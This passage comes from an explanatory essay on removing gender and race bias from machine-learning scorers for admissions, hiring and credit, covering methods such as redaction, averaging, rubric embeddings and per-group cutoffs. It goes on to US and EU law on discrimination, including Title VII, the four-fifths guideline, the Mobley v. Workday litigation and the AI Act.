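4. Software fills in the neutral alternatives and replaces each name with "FIRSTNAME LASTNAME".

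Redaction doesn't force the groups to have equal averages, and it leaves an applicant's courses, jobs and achievements alone.

Redaction also leaves many traces of gender. The instructions to the model exempt professions and interests such as nursing, engineering and ballet, and a model could still predict gender from the redacted admissions documents with an AUC of 81.2 percent. More aggressive editing would reduce these traces and the bias that a scorer can inherit from them. But deleting every job and hobby that is more common among women would also delete evidence of what applicants can do, the same drawback as orthogonalization.

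### Averaging over male and female versions

Marginalization keeps the gender cues but gives every applicant both sets. The institution makes a male-presenting version x_m and a female-presenting version x_f of each application, scores both, and combines them:

new score = w · h(x_m) + (1 − w) · h(x_f)

where h is the original scorer and w a weight between 0 and 1. Isley and colleagues took the replacement names from past applicants of the appropriate gender and the same home country. If someone changes the pronouns and the name on an application and submits it again, the procedure produces the same pair of versions, so the combined score stays the same on average.

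This guarantee did not protect women in the admissions data, because averaging cancels women's 0.67-point advantage, which apparently stood in for strengths missing from the embeddings. With equal weights, averaging the versions lowers a typical woman's score by about 0.33 points and raises a typical man's by the same amount. Choosing another w moves everyone's score up or down together, so women still lose 0.67 points relative to men.

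Averaging helps women once the labels are biased enough against them, but by less than it should. At a male advantage of b = 1, the scorer rates male-presenting versions 1.15 points higher, and averaging removes that gap. Removing only the added bias would have raised women by 1.82 points relative to men and left them 0.67 points ahead, as their records justified.

In the comparison by Isley and colleagues, marginalization generally did better than redaction. But compared with their own method, described below, it admitted substantially fewer women and a much less academically prepared class. It also leaves subtler traces of gender in place, because the two versions differ only in explicit cues.

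### Training with the attribute and holding it constant

When applicant data comes in tables instead of documents, an institution can neutralize gender more simply. It includes the gender field when it trains the scorer, then enters the same value for everyone when it scores applicants. A linear scorer trained this way has the form α·r + c·g, where c is the weight on gender, so α should measure only what the other inputs contribute among people of the same gender. Entering one value of g for everyone adds the same amount to every score. Unlike an eraser, this method doesn't force equal averages, because women with more experience still get credit for it through α.

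In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) distinguish the direct effect of using race from the proxy effects that arise when a model uses inputs correlated with race, such as criminal history. They propose two statistical corrections meant to eliminate both effects, even if every input correlates with race.

Legal scholars also call this practice orthogonalization, although it doesn't change the embedding. Gillis (2024), in *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, tested it on American mortgage data and German credit data using the lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to zero. The weight on race or sex varied from one fitted model to another and was sometimes zero. Once the attribute was held constant across borrowers, the models produced meaningfully different outcomes and disparities between groups. An earlier summary of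 the work, *Challenges to eliminating protected characteristics from credit decisions* (2021), adds that even small amounts of noise changed which variables the lasso selected.

Suppose, for example, that another input is an exact copy of the gender field. Predictions then depend only on the sum of the two weights, and the lasso's penalty is the same however that sum is divided, as long as the weights don't have opposite signs. A trivial change in the data can therefore determine whether the gender field gets all of c or none of it. If it gets none, holding the field constant removes none of the bias. Ridge regression would split the weight evenly, so half of the bias would remain with one copy and nine tenths with nine copies.

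Document embeddings come close to containing such copies, since those in the admissions study predicted gender with an AUC of 99.6 percent, so they suit this method poorly. Gillis objects more broadly that the method needs an accurate estimate of how the attribute relates to the outcome, while a penalized model selects whatever inputs predict efficiently. She concludes that inspecting a model's inputs is a doubtful basis for discrimination law.

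*De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (Tenev, 2024) tests averaging on real mortgage approval data with simulated ethnic bias added. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, reproduced the bias without using ethnicity as an input. Tenev compared three remedies: averaging the model's predictions over the possible ethnicities, giving each applicant the most favorable of those predictions, and penalizing any association between predictions and ethnicity during training. The remedies recovered some of the original decisions, but the results depended on whether the bias worked through a proxy for ethnicity.

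### Replacing the embedding with a rubric

With rubric embeddings, the institution lists what it wants to know about applicants and has a language model score every application on that list, rather than removing gender from a general-purpose embedding. Isley and colleagues worked with the public policy program's admissions staff to define 396 measures.

| Part of the application | Measures | Examples |
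|---|---|---|
| Essays | 14 | Clarity, grammar, answering the question |
| Work history | 8 | Years in each sector, seniority |
| Letters of recommendation | 39 | Strength of endorsement, technical skills mentioned |
| Academic record | 335 | Grades in microeconomics or calculus, honors |

Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series filled in the scores. The scorer used these scores as inputs instead of the 1,000 numbers from the documents. The rubric contains no demographic information.

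Isley and colleagues then trained scorers on labels with the artificial advantage for men, raising b from 0 to 2.5. At every level of bias, the rubric scorer treated male-presenting and female-presenting versions of an application almost identically. It also always selected the class with the best gender balance and the highest true scores, ahead of ordinary embeddings, redaction and marginalization. The methods ranked the same when the researchers judged the class by its college grades and its scores on the GRE, a standardized test for graduate admissions.

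The extra information in an ordinary embedding was useful mainly for predicting the bias. Scorers that used ordinary embeddings, alone or together with the rubric, predicted the biased labels more accurately than the rubric scorer, but the rubric scorer was more accurate on the officers' original scores. The officers based those scores almost entirely on qualities that the rubric measures, so ordinary embeddings added little information except gender.

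That explanation also implies that the test favored the rubric scorer. The researchers built the rubric from the officers' guidelines and from watching them evaluate applicants, then treated the officers' scores as correct. A strength that officers habitually overlook would be missing from both the rubric and the scores, so the test could not detect the omission. The bias added for the test depended only on gender, which the rubric leaves out. Bias that works through legitimate criteria, such as too little credit for public service, would distort the rubric scorer's weights too. The researchers acknowledge this limit, but their experiment doesn't measure it.

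The people who proposed the method also evaluated it, using 1,112 applications from one admissions round of one program. An independent trial with naturally biased labels would be much stronger evidence.

Adopting a rubric takes a lot of work. Isley and colleagues attended committee discussions and manually reviewed cases where the language model and people disagreed. Measures such as college major can still contain some gender information, and a rating of a recommendation letter may reflect the recommender's prejudice. An institution should therefore check how well its rubric predicts gender, as it would with an embedding. Leaving out group membership can also be a disadvantage. Isley and colleagues mention medical risks that differ between groups, and affirmative action policies that take group membership into account. Still, a rubric lets admissions officers see and debate the criteria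 used to judge applicants.

### Setting a separate cutoff for each group

An institution can also leave the scores unchanged and adjust the decision. Hardt and colleagues achieve equal opportunity by choosing a separate cutoff for each group so that the same share of qualified applicants from each group passes.

1. Score a past pool whose qualifications are known.
2. For each group, work out what share of the qualified applicants would pass at every possible cutoff.
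3. Among the pairs of cutoffs with equal shares, choose the pair that fills the available places.
4. Apply to each new applicant the cutoff for that person's group.

In the pool with normally distributed quality and 200 places, these cutoffs are 0.96 for women and 0.74 for men, much closer together than the 1.09 and 0.59 that demographic parity requires. About 40 percent of the qualified applicants in each group pass.

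The method requires no retraining, and steps 2 and 3 use only aggregate counts. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the original scores are nearly as good as possible, the adjusted decisions are nearly the best that equal opportunity allows. Equalized odds is harder to achieve because one cutoff per group usually can't equalize both error rates. A group may need two cutoffs, with a lottery for people who score between them. In the credit-score data, equalized odds kept 80.2 percent of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8 percent for equal opportunity, because it required classifying every group as poorly as the group with the least informative scores.

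Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in equal opportunity because it shifts the burden of poor information from applicants to the lender. Under a single cutoff, a lender that can't tell which members of a small group will repay may reject most of them. Equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of reliable borrowers in that group as in any other, so the lender loses money on the resulting defaults and has a reason to find better data.

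Hardt and colleagues warn that their method needs reliable outcome labels, but it tolerates labels that miss qualified applicants at random. Suppose again that officers overlook a random 100 of the 300 qualified women. The remaining 200 are still a fair sample, so the share of them who pass a given cutoff is about the same as for all 300. Conditional erasure went wrong on the same records because it depends on the recorded qualification rates. If the officers instead demanded more of women, the women they recorded as qualified would be stronger than qualified women in general, so the measured share and the women's cutoff would both be too high. Regrading a sample of applications without gender cues would provide better labels for setting the cutoffs.

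### Open and hidden adjustment

Separate cutoffs use each applicant's gender openly, which carries a legal risk that makes methods that hide gender attractive. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that hidden adjustment treats individuals worse than open adjustment does. They study methods that use gender during training to bring selection rates closer together, but not when scoring new applicants. The resulting model can favor women only by favoring characteristics more common among women.

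In a simulation of 2,000 job applicants, the women average 5 years of experience and the men 11, and women tend to have longer hair. Past hiring depended only on experience. An ordinary classifier is 96 percent accurate but hires women at 26 percent of the men's rate. A constrained classifier that never receives gender makes the rates almost equal by rewarding long hair, and its accuracy falls to 74 percent. It rejects several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepts some long-haired men with too little experience.

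The same thing happened with about 9,000 real applicants to a master's program in computer science. Lipton and colleagues changed a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections in the data, then trained a constrained model. Among the half of applicants reserved for testing, the constraint turned 43 admissions into rejections. Five of those rejected were women, all with characteristics more typical of male applicants. Gender was hard to predict in these data, with an AUC of 59 percent, so the model often helped or penalized the wrong people.

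Lipton and colleagues also prove that separate cutoffs for each group are the most accurate way to reach any given pair of selection rates. Suppose a rule admits the 100 women and the 100 men with the highest predicted chances of success. Any other rule that admits 100 of each must replace some of them with people of the same gender whose predicted chances are lower. This can't improve accuracy and usually reduces it. The proof assumes that the predicted chances are correct, which they won't be if the labels are biased.

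The measured advantage of separate cutoffs varied. At the same accuracy, they raised women's admission rate to 78.3 percent of men's, compared with 77.6 percent for the constrained model. The constrained model could not raise this ratio further, but separate cutoffs raised it to about 100 percent while losing less than one more percentage point of accuracy. On four of five public datasets, separate cutoffs brought the ratio to about 100 percent at the constrained model's accuracy, while the constrained model's own ratios ranged from 69 to 102 percent.

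Like the constrained models in these experiments, the usual erasers treat applicants differently depending on how typical their documents are of women or men. Separate cutoffs treat all women alike and all men alike, and they preserve the ranking within each group. If women are the group to protect, the institution can also ensure that no woman faces a higher cutoff than before. Policymakers may find two cutoffs easier to debate than a tuning parameter in a training procedure.

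This argument compares two ways of reaching the same selection rates but doesn't show that those rates should be equal. Lipton and colleagues note that their results don't apply directly to equal opportunity, although equal-opportunity cutoffs also preserve the ranking within each group. They also accept that open adjustment may correct for past discrimination in some settings and amount to discrimination in others.

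### Choosing a procedure

The choice of procedure depends mainly on whether the labels are trustworthy and whether the groups' true qualification rates differ. When the labels are suspect, determining whether the rates differ requires outside evidence, such as blind regrading. If the labels are biased and the true rates also differ, orthogonalization improves the balance between the groups only when the bias is larger than the true gap. The table assumes that separate cutoffs are lawful.

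| | True qualification rates are similar | True qualification rates differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels are trustworthy** | Keep the ordinary scorer and check its true-positive rates. Orthogonalization has little to correct. | Add any missing information about qualifications. If gaps in true-positive rates remain, use equal-opportunity cutoffs, or conditional erasure with a linear scorer. |
| **Labels are biased** | Use orthogonalization, or a rubric if staff can define the criteria. | Use a rubric, and regrade a sample to check its weights and set any separate cutoffs. Avoid conditional erasure based on the biased labels. |

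## What the law allows

US law generally lets an institution ignore applicants' gender and race, but rarely lets it balance its selections by them. Orthogonalization resembles ignoring them in that the usual erasers don't need a new applicant's group as an input. It also resembles balancing, because the eraser is fitted on recorded group membership, and full independence from group membership gives each group places in proportion to its share of applicants.

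Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, covers two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, such as rejecting an applicant because she is a woman. Disparate impact arises when a practice that looks neutral excludes one group more than another without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs where neither was significantly related to performance.

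*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies, describes the three steps of a disparate-impact claim.

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
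3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

An orthogonalized scorer could be the less discriminatory alternative in a disparate-impact claim. If erasing gender narrows the gap in selection rates and barely lowers accuracy, someone rejected by the ordinary scorer could argue that the employer should have used the orthogonalized one. But an employer that uses it risks a disparate-treatment claim from the group that loses places. The Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of a majority group face no extra burden in bringing such a claim.

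### The ban on adjusting test scores

Title VII (42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l), 2011) forbids employers to adjust applicants' scores on employment-related tests, set different cutoffs or change the results in any other way on the basis of sex, race, color, national origin or religion.

Congress added this ban in 1991 to end "race norming". Public employment offices had been converting aptitude-test scores to percentiles within each applicant's racial or ethnic group, so a Black applicant at the 70th percentile of Black test takers got the same reported score as a white applicant at the 70th percentile of white test takers. *Issues in Equity and Law*, a chapter published by the National Academies, describes how the Departments of Labor and Justice disagreed before the ban about whether this practice was lawful and fair.

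The table gives a plain reading of the ban for the procedures covered so far. Only the first row follows directly from the text.

| Procedure | How group membership enters | Likely position under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs | Sets each applicant's cutoff | Forbidden for employment tests |
| Regression residuals | The formula subtracts the average of the applicant's own group | Very close to race norming |
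| MUtE | Each entry becomes a percentile within the predicted group | Close to race norming, with a guessed group |
| Mean projection, LEACE | Only in fitting the formula | Open to dispute |
| Redaction, rubric | Not used in scoring | Little risk |

It is unclear whether a résumé scorer counts as an "employment related test". It is also unclear whether mean projection and LEACE alter results "on the basis of" sex, since each applies the same formula to everyone. A defender could say that the change depends on an applicant's wording, not on sex, as in the two-number example. A critic could reply that the institution chose the direction to remove only because it separates women from men.

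The ban covers employment, so it doesn't apply to university admissions or lending. But outside mortgage lending, federal credit rules generally forbid lenders to ask about an applicant's race or sex, so many lack the labels needed to fit an eraser.

### Designing a test and discarding its results

The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters outperformed the other candidates. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would be liable if it kept the results. A federal appeals court extended this reasoning to sex in 2011, as the Office of Legal Counsel notes.

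The Court distinguished between discarding a test's results and designing the test. Before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. An employer that fits its eraser on past applicants and fixes the scorer before new applications arrive can rely on this distinction. An employer that ranks this year's applicants, finds too few women near the top, and then erases gender and reranks them is much closer to New Haven's position.

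### Balancing or a neutral rule

Isley and colleagues warn that orthogonalization "might itself constitute illegal gender (or racial) 'balancing'". They cite *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina and repeated that outright racial balancing is unconstitutional. They don't develop the argument, but most of it follows from their lemma on proportional shares. An institution that knew of this result when it chose the method would have difficulty claiming that the proportional shares were unintended.

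The comparison with Harvard is imperfect. Harvard's admissions officers could consider each applicant's race, whereas the same projection is applied to every applicant's embedding. The ruling also concerned race, and courts review government distinctions based on sex somewhat less strictly. Sex discrimination in admissions to a graduate program like the one in the study can still violate Title IX, the law on sex discrimination in federally funded education.

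Isley and colleagues also point to two appeals-court rulings from 2023 that upheld admissions rules without any racial criterion. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*, a selective public high school in Virginia had dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for the best students at each middle school. Asian American students' share of the offers fell from about 73 to 54 percent. The court upheld the policy in part because these students made up just under half of the applicants and so were still admitted at a higher rate than average. *Boston Parent Coalition v. School Committee* concerned a plan that awarded most places at Boston's selective schools by ranking students within their zip codes. White and Asian American students lost places under the plan but kept more than a proportional share.

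The comparison used in the Virginia case favors orthogonalization, because no group does worse than average when selection rates are equal. But when the Supreme Court declined to hear that case in 2024, Justice Samuel Alito dissented, objecting that the appeals court's reasoning would permit deliberate discrimination against any group that still did better than others. In the earlier pool of 1,000 applicants, women and men had the same selection rate under parity, but qualified women were only two thirds as likely to be selected as qualified men. A court that compared only selection rates would find no harm to those women.

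The two school plans ranked students by grades and used facts such as which school a student attended or where the student lived. An eraser is also harder to describe as neutral than these plans, because its formula comes from people's recorded race or gender.

### How the arguments apply to an eraser

These precedents concern a firefighters' exam and school admissions, so applying them to an eraser requires an analogy. A defender would stress that the institution fixed the formula in advance, applied it to everyone and never asked about a new applicant's group. The defender would add that the purpose was to stop the scorer from repeating unfair deductions in past scores. A critic would stress that the institution used group labels to build the formula, and that it also removes real differences in qualification.

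The Office of Legal Counsel agrees with the critic on the general principle. It argues that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter racial balance, and that the victims are the members of the group who are "balanced down". It cites Alito's dissent. The opinion is the government's view, not a court's, and doesn't discuss embeddings.

Under the same opinion, blind auditions are among the selection procedures presumed to be job related. A blind audition hides the player's gender but leaves the playing unchanged, so if more of the women play well, more women get in. Redaction works in much the same way. Full independence would also remove any difference in playing between men and women, which makes it much harder to defend as merely ignoring gender.

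Two variants described earlier seem easier to defend. One is conditional erasure, which lets selection rates differ when qualification rates differ. The other is an eraser fitted to male and female versions of the same documents, which doesn't use anyone's recorded gender and is less likely to remove real differences in experience.

An employer's purpose matters under another part of Title VII, which generally lets an applicant establish a violation by showing that race or sex was "a motivating factor" in a decision, even if other factors contributed. An employer with results from blind regrading can show that it was correcting a measured error. An employer whose staff discussed only the share of women among new hires in internal messages has a much weaker case.

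Employers once had another possible defense. The Supreme Court allowed some voluntary affirmative action plans in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), which concerned sex. The Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later rulings have undercut both decisions. In the summer of 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, rescinded its 1979 guidelines on such plans. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can therefore no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith.

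### The four-fifths guideline

Federal agencies screen for disparate impact by comparing groups' selection rates. Under the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), they generally treat a rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. According to the agencies' *Questions & Answers*, a process with adverse impact is unlawful unless the employer can justify it.

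Linear erasure does not ensure that an employer meets the threshold. In the earlier example, where men and women had the same average score but men's scores varied more, women's selection rate was 81 percent of men's when the top fifth of applicants were selected, just above the threshold. When only the top 5 percent were selected, it was 53 percent.

Accurate selection can also fail the four-fifths test. In the pool with normally distributed quality, ranking equal numbers of women and men by true quality admitted 134 women and 66 men, so the men's selection rate was 49 percent of the women's. Equal-opportunity cutoffs admitted about 120 women and 80 men, a ratio of 67 percent. In either case, an employer would have to show that its procedure is job related, but it wouldn't have to equalize the rates.

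### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Employers have faced less pressure to meet the guideline since 2025. In April of that year, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC had already deleted its guidance on assessing adverse impact from hiring algorithms. In a letter to the agency's chair, Representative Bobby Scott cited a September 2025 report that it would close pending disparate-impact charges.

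Title VI bans race discrimination in federally funded programs, including those at universities. In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded parts of its Title VI regulations, reasoning that the law covers only intentional discrimination. A university therefore has little to gain under federal law from equalizing selection rates by race, and doing so still risks a claim of racial balancing.

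On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. In its view, an employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, while an applicant must prove both that the practice caused the disparity and that an alternative would be equally effective, including in cost. Under this standard, an employer could justify refusing to erase protected attributes from embeddings if doing so reduced accuracy even slightly.

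The opinion doesn't bind courts, and lawyers disagree about which agencies it binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, while the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies.

Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring rules, and the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). In October 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records (Colvin (2026), *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). By that month it had also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw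 Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Title VII is still in force, and the National Law Review points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce its disparate-impact rules. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends those rules in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) as one of the few existing checks on automated screening. She says the test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

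The larger federal risk may now come from trying to equalize outcomes. The EEOC's enforcement plan for 2025–2029 prioritizes disparate treatment, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission*. A contributor to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) who welcomed the June opinion expects the agency to sue firms that made race-conscious decisions to avoid disparate-impact suits. An employer that removes race from applicant embeddings for that reason could be among those sued.

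### State and city rules

State and local rules often take the opposite approach. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. In California, regulations in force since October 2025 make an employer's anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law in force since October 1, 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims.

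New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation. The audit compares selection rates by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. It can therefore show a gap for Black women even when an eraser has equalized averages for women and men and for each racial group.

For a tool that gives scores, the city's audit measures the share of each group that scores above the median. In the example with unequal spread, exactly half of each group does, so the ratio is 1.00. But the same scorer's ratio was well below four fifths when only the top 5 percent were selected. An employer that hires only the highest scorers should also check the rates at its actual cutoff.

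### Mobley v. Workday

In the best-known lawsuit over hiring algorithms, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to screen applicants, for discrimination by race, age and disability. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. If that theory succeeds, a vendor that sells orthogonalized scores could face the same claims as the employers that use them.

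In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed applicants to join a collective action against Workday over age discrimination. Workday argued that federal age law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, a view that two appeals courts share, according to HR Dive. Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument in March 2026. In July she refused to allow an immediate appeal, after a June ruling had let claims under California law proceed, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The Justice Department's opinion on Title VII expressly excludes age discrimination.

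Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Workday opposed class actions that it said could include millions of applicants. Workday also asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. One disputed feature compares a résumé with a job posting. Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions and that each customer configures the tools. Mills gives March 9, 2027 as the hearing date.

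In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results in their legal work (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). If engineers test an eraser in the ordinary course of business, their tests may not get the same protection.

### Sensitive data under the EU's AI Act

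The European Union's AI Act treats systems for hiring, university admissions and consumer credit scoring as high-risk. It permits the developers of such systems to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. Article 10(5) sets these main conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job
- the developer limits reuse of the data, secures it and controls who has access
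- no other party receives the data
- the developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends
- the developer records why the processing was necessary

The first condition could rule out fitting an eraser on applicants' recorded ethnicity if artificially altered documents work just as well. The deletion rule makes it harder to refit the eraser each year or check selection rates later. Race, ethnicity, religion and health are sensitive data in this sense, but gender and age are not. An institution that erases gender therefore needs only an ordinary legal basis under EU data protection law.

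The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these rules from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for hiring systems until December 2, 2027 at the latest. The date may have changed since then, and the current consolidated text gives the one in force.

Permission to process the data doesn't make the resulting selection lawful. In *Marschall* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice allowed an employer to prefer women over equally qualified men, provided that the employer still considered each man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the court rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to sufficiently qualified candidates of the underrepresented sex over better-qualified rivals. In the normally distributed pool with 200 places, equalizing selection rates replaced 34 women with 34 less qualified men. By analogy with *Abrahamsson*, an employer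 would find this much harder to defend than a preference between equally qualified candidates.
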